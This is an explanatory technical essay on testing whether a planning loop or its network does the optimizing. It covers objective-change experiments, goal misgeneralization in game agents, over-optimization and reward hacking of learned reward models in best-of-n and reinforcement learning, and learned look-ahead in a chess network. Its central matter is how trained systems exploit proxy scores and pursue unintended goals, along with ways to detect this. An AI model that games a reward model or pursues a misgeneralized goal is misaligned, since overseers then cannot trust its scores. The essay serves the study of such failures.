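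The distance to g(x) shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at every step. If g(x) is the correct answer, this loop satisfies the constraint of Hadou and colleagues exactly in every case, not just on average. It recovers from added noise because each step recomputes g(x), and it is also path independent. For least squares with a unique solution, g(x) is a fixed matrix times x, so a single layer could compute it.

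A learned energy can hide the same shortcut. If the energy is the squared distance between y and g(x), gradient descent on it looks like a search, but the network has already computed the answer, g(x), before the first step.

In this simple case, the shortcut could be detected from the log, since extending the first step by a factor of 1/ε gives the final answer. A less regular release would be harder to detect. Researchers therefore try to decode the final answer from early hidden states. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) does this for a language model that repeats its layers 24 times. At each repetition, the model's output layer turned the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. About half of the predictions had reached their final value by repetition 16, and 81% by repetition 23, so almost a fifth changed in the last repetition.

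Finding the final answer early shows that later steps weren't needed to produce it. Failing to find it is less conclusive, because the output layer may be unable to decode early states, as with Huginn. How much less conclusive depends on the training. HRM and TRM are trained with a loss on the decoded answer at every step, so failing to output a solution that was already decodable would raise the loss. Their long plateaus are therefore fairly good evidence that the solution wasn't yet available to the output layer. The standard unrolled optimizer was trained only on its last output, so poor earlier outputs didn't raise its loss.

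The result depends on the decoder. TRM's output layer picks the most likely digit for each cell separately. Krishna and colleagues replaced this with a program that searched for a combination that obeyed the rules, using the four most likely digits for each blank. This raised the share of puzzles solved from the same network output by 22.3 percentage points, but using only three digits per blank made almost no difference. With all nine digits, the program would be an ordinary Sudoku solver that needs no network, so part of the gain at four digits comes from the program's own search.

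## Changing the stated objective at test time to see whether outputs follow it

A loop can improve the stated objective at every step even if it only copies out an answer its network has already computed. To test whether the loop is optimizing the objective, an experimenter can freeze the network, give the loop a new objective, and measure how far the output moves towards the new optimum. A loop that only copies would keep producing the old answer.

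The network must not receive the new objective. Many planning networks take a goal as an input and can produce a decent plan for an unfamiliar goal in a single pass, so the output would follow the new goal even with the loop switched off.

### How far the output should move

Suppose the loop minimizes (x − c)² by gradient descent, starting from the network's guess, x_0. The slope is 2(x − c), so a step of size η shrinks the distance to c by a factor of 1 − 2η. After T steps,

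x_T = (1 − 2η)^T × x_0 + [1 − (1 − 2η)^T] × c.

The first term is what remains of the network's guess. If c changes but x_0 doesn't, a fraction 1 − (1 − 2η)^T of the change reaches the output. With η = 0.1, this is 20% after one step, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

A figure of 20% may therefore mean only that the loop stopped early, or it may mean that the network keeps pulling the answer back. Suppose the loop minimizes (x − c)² + 4(x − a)², where a is the value the network pulls toward. With the same step size, this loop reaches 0.2c + 0.8a in one step and stays there. After one step, both this loop and the plain loop have followed 20% of a change in c. After ten, the plain loop has followed 89%, while this one is still at 20%. The experimenter should vary the number of steps as well as the objective, and check where the share of the change followed levels off.

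The formula also shows why the network must not have access to c. If it does, and outputs 0.9c as its initial guess, the output follows 90% of any change in c before the loop takes a step, and 92% after one step.

Plans and puzzle grids have no position on a line, but their change can be measured by score instead. The old output's score under the new objective counts as 0%, and the best achievable score as 100%. In the example, if the network's guess lies at the old optimum, one step leaves 80% of the distance and therefore 64% of the squared error, so it counts as 36% by score instead of 20% by distance.

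### Planners that accept a new reward

Diffusion planners are the best-known systems whose objective can be replaced at test time. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. In a planner, the data are sequences of states and actions. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du et al., 2022) trained such a model, Diffuser, without any reward. At test time, the loop adjusts the plan slightly after each denoising step in the direction that raises a reward function, which the user can replace without changing the network.

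Janner and colleagues used one trained Diffuser for three block-stacking tasks with a robot arm, changing only the guide function. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is perfect, Diffuser scored 58.7 at building a tall tower, 45.6 at stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 at rearranging blocks to match a reference. The first task needed no guidance because the training data already showed towers. Two conventional methods that received the goals during training scored 0 on the other two tasks. This is good evidence that a loop can steer a frozen network to new objectives.

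This test is weaker evidence about which part does the optimizing. Diffuser's network never receives the reward function, but it does receive a plan that the guide has already adjusted, and it may complete the plan to match. In a maze test, the loop wrote the goal's position directly into the plan and the network filled in the route. Diffuser averaged 119.5 with fixed goals and 129.4 with goals that changed in every episode, while the best conventional method fell from 47.0 to 16.9. The network was trained on journeys between random places, so filling in a route to a new goal was the task it had learned.

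*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) separates the parts more cleanly. In its system, D-MPC, one network proposes sequences of actions and another predicts the resulting states. Ordinary code scores each sequence, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. The objective enters only through the scoring, so neither network can respond to a new one.

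Zhou and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-legged walker by setting the weight of the learned score to zero and substituting a hand-written reward that peaks when the body is at a target height. The walker lunged forward with its head down for a target of 0.9, balanced for 1.2 and jumped repeatedly for 1.4. They say that none of these behaviors was in the training data. The proposal network received no information about the target, so the selection step must account for the differences. But they present single episodes as a qualitative demonstration, so we don't know what fraction of the achievable reward the walker obtained.

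In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues amortized the planner by training a small network to imitate its choices in one pass. On six locomotion tasks with the original rewards, the network averaged 65.08, against 65.98 for the planner and 41.92 for a similar network trained directly on the data. The planner and its imitation are therefore hard to tell apart by these scores. Changing the objective would separate them, because the imitation has no input for a reward and a new target height could not change its outputs.

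### When the network's preferences compete with the reward

A guided diffusion planner doesn't simply maximize the new reward. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, state what their planner for a four-legged robot tries to sample. If p(τ) is the probability that the network gives to a plan τ, and R(τ) is the reward, the target is proportional to

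p(τ) × exp(λR(τ)),

restricted to plans that obey the constraints. The number λ sets the strength of the reward.

Suppose the network gives plan A a probability of 90% and plan B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. B's probability rises to only 23% with λ = 1 and to 69% with λ = 3. Even with λ = 3, a planner that samples exactly from this distribution would choose A almost a third of the time, however many steps it took. If the network gives B a probability of zero, no value of λ can raise it. The network's term has the same role as 4(x − a)² in the worked example, so λ is a third quantity to vary, along with the objective and the number of steps.

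This system handles constraints differently. After each denoising step, the loop moves the plan to the nearest one that respects the limits, such as how far a joint may bend. The network can't override these limits, but it still influences everything they leave open. The planner also ranks several finished candidates by reward, so the objective can affect the result again at that stage.

Huang and colleagues warn that the training data may not cover objectives such as saving energy, so they run the planner and train the network further on the most successful trajectories. This probably helps the robot, but it also stores the results of earlier optimization in the weights. The objective-change test must then use objectives that were absent from both rounds of training.

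The reward in their planner can combine hand-written terms with a learned one, and a user can mix several rewards by choosing a weight for each. Changing the weights is an especially convenient way to run the test because it produces a series of optima instead of one.

### Objectives built from learned parts

Another way to make a new objective is to combine familiar pieces. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, train networks to give low energy to solutions of small subproblems, then add the energies to represent a larger problem. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause of three terms holds. A problem with 400 clauses becomes a sum of 400 energies, and adding another clause adds another energy to the sum without retraining.

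Their loop keeps a population of candidate answers that start as noise. At each noise level, it copies candidates in proportion to exp(−E), where E is the total energy, then perturbs them and moves them down the slope of E. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, this method beat networks trained to output whole solutions on most benchmarks considered. The benchmarks covered 3-SAT, graph coloring, and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, including larger instances of each.

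When training covers only the small pieces, the network can't have stored answers to the large problems, so the loop must be doing much of the combining. But a sum of separately trained energies can have false minima that trap the loop, as the two swapped digits trapped the single-cell Sudoku loop. The population of candidates helps the loop escape them. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses bowl-shaped energies, whose sum is also bowl-shaped.

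In these systems, people can read how the objective combines its parts, but each part is itself a learned objective. An output that follows the total energy can still be wrong if the network scores one clause incorrectly.

### Policies that keep pursuing the old target

Many trained policies have no loop and nowhere to enter an objective. The experimenter can still learn what they pursue by changing the situation so that the intended goal and its usual companions come apart. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with networks trained on simple video games:

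| Game | Training | Test | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | The right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The top right corner |
| Maze with colored objects | Yellow line as the goal | Yellow gem and red line | Usually the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with few keys | Twice as many keys as chests | All the keys, including useless ones |

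The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes. Langosco and colleagues call the failure *goal misgeneralization* because the skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't. The intended reward stayed the same throughout, whereas it changed in the planner experiments. The failure also depended on small details of training, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the result.

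An agent that misses the coin might merely be incompetent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore adds the condition that the model can achieve the intended goal in the new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) requires a single alternative reward that the agent maximizes in both the training and the test environments. Langosco and colleagues compare how well two hypotheses explain the agent's path: that it is heading for some goal, or that it is following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that got lost had a 7% probability. The same comparison would help with a planner that fails to follow a new objective, but it quickly requires too much computation in large environments.

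The CoinRun system also outputs a value estimate, which guides training. This estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. So the value estimate was tied to the wall and the policy produced rightward movement, while the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. A planner that used this policy to propose actions and this value estimate to score them would combine two different wrong targets.

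*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if such a planner's reward model is biased, a more accurate model of the environment lets the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently.

None of this shows that the networks search internally, since a network could follow a simple rule like "move right" without searching. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, the learned internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described.

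### Adapting to changed consequences

One can also keep the goal and change the effects of the system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the chance of cheese on the right drops to 10%, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

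The definition also requires the adaptation to disappear when the decision no longer affects anything, which provides a useful control. If the mouse's choice did not affect where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the position of the cheese. The equivalent for a loop is to compute the score from some fixed answer instead of the current one. If changing the objective still changes the output, information about the objective is reaching the network by another route.

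Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They count the training process that produced it as an agent, since retraining in a changed environment would yield a different policy. They reason similarly about a thermostat, which would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room, though its designers would have built it differently for such a heater. By this definition, a frozen network inside a planning loop can be part of an agent even if the network is not itself an agent.

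D-MPC provides a rough example. Zhou and colleagues restricted a joint in the walker's foot, and the score fell from 76.2 to 22.7. They then retrained only the model that predicts the effects of actions, using 100 episodes with the faulty joint, and the score rose to 30.7. The proposals and scoring function did not change, so the improvement came from planning with better predictions. It recovered only 15% of the loss, but a walker with a bad foot may not be able to do much better. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) later repeated this test and found that adding a learned ranker made performance worse at first, because choosing high-return plans took the planner further from familiar situations.

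The definition requires that the system be able to get information about the change. Withholding the new objective from the network isolates the loop's contribution, but it also leaves untested whether the network could adapt. A language model that doesn't respond to an unstated change may respond well when the prompt describes it. A fuller experiment would therefore give the new objective to the loop alone, to the network alone, to both, and to neither. If the network adapts when only it receives the new objective and the loop is off, the network can do some of the optimizing itself.

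### Redirecting a search inside the network

If a network contains a search, researchers could in principle change the search's objective directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes this under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for the goal they want, find the search, and connect the two. Wentworth assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a general search that accepts different goals, and that interpretability tools are good enough to find both.

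This experiment would be the internal counterpart of giving the loop a new objective. Behavior that followed the inserted goal would be strong evidence of an internal search. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have edited the wrong component. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the network's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy.

An objection in the discussion below Wentworth's post applies equally to loops outside the network. A search that compares ten plans, or even a million, depends heavily on which plans it considers, so changing the goal may leave most of the work unchanged. One commenter points out that the chess engine Stockfish could search for a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its rules for recognizing promising moves and its tables of solved endgames all concern winning.

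Wentworth replies that a general search can generate its own shortcuts. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a useful guide wherever the goal is. Such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. By the end, the two sides partly agree that a network could have a general search that calls itself on smaller problems, in which case researchers would need to redirect only the outermost call. They still disagree about whether trained networks are likely to work this way. Stockfish seems a better guide to systems trained for one purpose, while a model trained on many tasks is more likely to learn a general method.

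### Interpreting failure and success

Stockfish's difficulty with pawns illustrates one reason a loop can fail to follow a new objective even if it really does optimize for it, which is that its proposals may not include anything good. If the network produces a suitable plan only once in a thousand attempts, a loop that picks the best of 100 will usually have no suitable plan to choose. Zhou and colleagues likewise expect proposals to be poor, and more search to be needed, when a task is very different from anything in training.

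The experimenter can check for this by adding a known good answer for the new objective to the candidates. If the loop selects it, the scoring works and the problem was that the loop hadn't proposed a good enough answer. If the loop rejects it, something besides the new objective must be affecting the choice. For a loop that revises one answer instead of selecting among many, the experimenter can start at the new optimum and see whether the loop stays there.

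Even if outputs follow the new objective, the network may still be choosing among equally good answers, as it did in the Sudoku with a thousand solutions. If the answer has two parts, x and y, but the objective is still (x − c)², the loop moves x to c and leaves y wherever the network put it. In a short run, the loop would also barely move a part of the answer that the objective weights very slightly.

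The walker may be a real instance. Its height reward did not include forward motion, yet it lunged forward when the target height was low. The forward motion probably came from the proposal network, which had learned from recordings of a walking robot. Another possible explanation is that a low crouch is difficult to hold in one place.

Testing more objectives of the same kind would not reveal such a preference, because they would all leave the same part of the answer free. For their proof, Kenton and colleagues also have to assume that an agent ranks equally good decision rules in a fixed order and always takes the first, but the diagram their method produces doesn't record that order. To find a network's preferences among equally good answers, an experimenter would instead have to hold the objective fixed and change the network.

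## Telling real improvement from exploitation of a learned objective

An output can satisfy a new objective perfectly and still be poor if the objective is a trained model. Many loops optimize a *learned objective* because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or an attractive picture. For language models, it is usually a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. A loop can raise the reward model's score by finding better answers or by finding answers that the model scores too highly. The score's iteration curve rises in both cases, so it shows only that the loop is good at raising the score. Readable code doesn't help much either, because the criterion it applies is in the reward model's weights.

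AlphaGo Zero's search also follows learned estimates, but its game results show whether the search helped. Other systems need a similar *independent score*, a measure of quality that the loop does not optimize.

A rare error in a reward model can spoil the result. Suppose the true quality of a network's answers follows a standard bell curve with an average of 0. One answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns it a higher score than any honest answer, although its true quality is 0. The reward model judges the rest perfectly. The loop is *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the network.

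| Number of answers (n) | Chance that a trick answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, while true quality peaks and then falls back to its starting level. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because the reward model judges 99.9% of the network's answers correctly.

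### Measuring over-optimization with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Then they optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

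They optimized with both best-of-n, a test-time loop that leaves the network unchanged, and reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that the network produces high-scoring answers directly. Reinforcement learning is therefore a form of amortization. To compare the two methods on one scale, they used the KL divergence to measure how far each had moved the distribution of answers from the original network's.

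For best-of-n, this distance follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has a probability density of n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so

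KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score, R, fits these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fit well at n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

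Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and for best-of-n both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two model sizes, so it is weak evidence that over-optimization depends mainly on the proxy.

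Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average has a true quality about 2 points above average. Half of any gain in score is then noise, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to prefer length even where it no longer helps.

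The gold model makes errors too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would probably disagree with that ranking. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between labels and what people want, so it probably leaves out part of the problem.

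The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the independent score. Writing longer answers is an obvious way to exploit a judge, but correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

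### How much optimization a learned score can support

A scorer trained on more comparisons can guide a longer search, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the qualities of different answers are independent. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true quality is at most

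σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the labels contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect selector can only pick the best of the answers it knows about, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log m) spreads above average. If pM is 1,000, the second limit is 3.9σ. A thousand times more data raises it to only 5.4σ.

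Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise this ceiling, whatever selection method the loop uses. Real reward models generalize to answers that nobody compared, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

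A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. But a curve in log M fit nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment is good evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root.

### Best-of-n on problems with known answers

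Mathematics problems allow a more trustworthy check than a gold model because the experimenter knows the correct answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-n with four publicly available reward models and measured how often the selected answer was correct. For the small language model Phi-3-Mini, choosing among 8,192 answers changed accuracy as follows, compared with the network's own accuracy:

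| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The uncertainty is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the others. The network and the loop are the same in every row, so whether the loop helps or harms depends only on the scorer. With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score kept rising.

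Huang and colleagues also explain why a reward model with a small average error can still fail. Let ε² be its mean squared error on the network's ordinary answers. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected answers can be as large as n·ε², and the average error as large as √n·ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error could reach 0.1 with 100 answers and 1 with 10,000. They prove that some problems come close to this worst case, although most real problems may be milder.

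The proposed remedy discards answers that score below a threshold λ and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to its score minus λ. One wildly overrated answer has less influence this way than when the program always takes the top answer. A setting β controls how cautious the selection is, and for any fixed β the guaranteed quality doesn't decline as n grows. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the two better reward models, it did about as well as best-of-n. These results use the best value of β, and choosing that value requires an independent measure of quality.

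*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the amount of optimization beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score still rises. Its method for choosing settings, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where the slope of true quality is zero. HedgeTune can set n for best-of-n, or the "temperature" λ for a softer version that picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × its score).

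Tests of HedgeTune scored language-model answers with small trained proxies and used a larger reward model as the true score. In the runs shown, HedgeTune found settings near the peak of the true score. For some proxies that disagreed with the true score throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimization increases. Khalaf and colleagues call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, although the theorem also allows steady improvement for some proxies. They state the theorem for any bounded reward, which is too broad. Suppose true quality is 1 for answers that the proxy ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of 0.40 for n = 1, 0.56 for n = 5, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.99 for n =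 5,000, so expected quality turns twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for averages over many prompts, but less so for a single prompt. In the riddle about holes, for example, the gold score of the selected answer went up, down and up again.

### Searching for images against one score and judging them by others

Exploitation is easy to see in image generators because researchers have several learned measures for scoring the same picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and some starting noises lead to better images than others. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for good starting noises for the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, keeping the image that scored highest on one of these measures (the *verifier*). They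 then scored the chosen image on the other measures.

The aesthetic score predicts human ratings of visual quality and ignores the text prompt. CLIPScore measures how well image and prompt match. ImageReward predicts human preferences more broadly. As a neutral judge, they asked the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to grade each image from 0 to 100 on five criteria. These are the results of random search, averaged over 200 prompts:

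| Score used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each search raises its own target score the most. Searching for a high aesthetic score lowers the match with the prompt, while images chosen for a good match are less attractive. A search can also raise a score it doesn't target. ImageReward rises by 0.61 when the search targets it directly, by 0.25 (41% as much) when the search targets CLIPScore, and by 0.02 (3% as much) when the search targets the aesthetic score.

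Gemini's grades improved in every row, so the searches probably found somewhat better images. But Gemini is also a trained model and might share some preferences with the verifiers. On another benchmark, which checks whether images show the right colors, shapes and relations, searching for images with higher aesthetic scores made most results worse.

Some exploitation can't be detected by looking at images one at a time. When Ma and colleagues searched with an image classifier on simpler prompts that named only a category, the selected images became more recognizable but also more alike. The loss of variety showed up in FID, which compares whole collections of images. Searches that changed the starting noise only slightly at each step lost less variety, though on the text prompts they also gained a little less than random search.

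The same searches can expose a scorer's weak points. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests using the images these searches find to train a more robust verifier. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of similar retraining in reinforcement learning. If each of k rounds of optimization starts with a freshly trained reward model, their formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test, and the retraining leaves the part of the error due to noise unchanged.

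### Designs that someone can build or simulate

In engineering and biology, the independent score can be a physical measurement. *Offline model-based optimization* starts from a fixed set of past designs and their measured results. Researchers train a network to predict the result from the design, then run a loop that changes a design to raise the prediction. They can't take new measurements during the search.

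Suppose the strength of an alloy is 10x − x², where x is the percentage of an additive, and all past samples have x between 0 and 3. A straight line fitted to evenly spread samples predicts a strength of 7x + 1.5. The line is quite accurate in that range; at x = 3, for example, it predicts 22.5 and the true strength is 21. If a loop follows the line upward to x = 10, the predicted strength is 71.5 but the true strength is 0. The true strength rises until x = 5, where it peaks at 25, so the loop does improve the alloy at first, even outside the range of the data.

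*Design-Bench* (2022) collects such problems from many fields to compare methods under the same conditions. Simple methods, including plain gradient ascent on the predicted value, did comparatively well on it, so exploitation doesn't ruin every search against a learned predictor. *Design-Bench* describes how to judge finished designs without new measurements as an open problem.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) adds a penalty during training to discourage the predictor from overestimating designs near the edge of the data. The penalty uses designs that gradient ascent produces and the current predictor rates highly. In the alloy example, the line would bend down beyond x = 3, so the loop would stop closer to the known samples and might miss the best alloy at x = 5.

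### Checking for exploitation, and how the checks fail

The most direct check is to plot a second, independent score next to the learned one at every step. For a loop that revises one answer, this means scoring each intermediate answer, and for best-of-n, scoring the selected answer at each n. The check is less reliable when the two scores share errors. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the true quality, with variance 1, an error common to both scores, with variance 0.5, and an error of its own, also with variance 0.5. An answer 4 points above average on the learned score is then expected to be 3 points above average on the second score, but only 2 points above average in true quality. The second score would overstate the real improvement by half.

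Scorers can easily share errors if they learned from the same labels or started from the same pretrained model. Gao and colleagues mention "substantial correlation" between reward models as one reason their synthetic setup might not match real ones. A proof checker, a measurement or the outcome of a game is a safer check than another trained model. A score also stops being independent once someone uses it to choose between answers or settings. After Ma and colleagues combined three scores into one verifier, only Gemini's grade remained independent.

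When no independent score is available, researchers can train several scorers separately and treat disagreement as a warning. Averaging k scorers from the example above reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/k, so the shared half remains however many scorers are used. Disagreement can't reveal the shared error, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Ten straight lines fitted to ten sets of alloy samples would agree closely at x = 10 and all be wrong, but adding a curved model would expose the problem. A paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, is aptly subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

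Distance from the training data is another warning sign, since learned scores tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. MuZero's policy prior helps in a similar way by keeping the search near actions that its learned model predicts well. But distance doesn't measure error. Refusing every alloy with more than 3% of the additive would prevent the disaster at x = 10 but also rule out the best alloy. The KL formula for best-of-n gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 whether the program ranks answers by quality or alphabetically. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two methods need different limits. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

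The signal to stop the loop is a fall in the independent score, which usually comes after the two curves separate. With normally distributed noise, the learned score exceeds true quality from the first step, but further selection still improves true quality. In the alloy example, the prediction is already 11.5 points too high at x = 5, where the alloy is strongest. Small samples can hide a fall or suggest one that isn't there, and the score may recover after a real fall.

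The stopping point also varies between prompts. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know for a particular prompt, so a limit chosen from averages will be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

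## Why a large gain from iteration does not show that the network is not optimizing

Suppose a network solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 90% with its loop, and an independent score confirms that the gain is real. This gain does not show that the loop does the optimizing and the network only supplies rough guesses, because it does not measure how the network reached 40%. The network could get the same score by applying rules of thumb stored during training, or by running a short search of its own for the same objective and stopping too early to do better.

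A third network might optimize for something other than the stated objective. Suppose a network proposes delivery routes and a loop reduces their travel time, the stated objective, by swapping neighboring stops. But training has produced a network that searches thoroughly for routes past a certain filling station. These routes are slow, so the loop improves them a lot. The harder the network optimizes for passing the filling station, the worse its single-pass score is likely to be, and the larger the loop's gain looks. The final route may still pass the filling station if no swap of neighboring stops removes the detour.

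Telling these networks apart requires evidence from inside them. Researchers have collected such evidence for a chess program and for networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally plays with a tree search, which added 566 Elo points to its policy network in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. Despite this gain, the network could still look ahead within a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for this in the policy network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares.

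The experiments used chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about h4.

The first test was *activation patching*. Jenner and colleagues altered one piece on the board, ran the network on both positions, and copied the internal state of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. At layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role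 averaged only 0.55.

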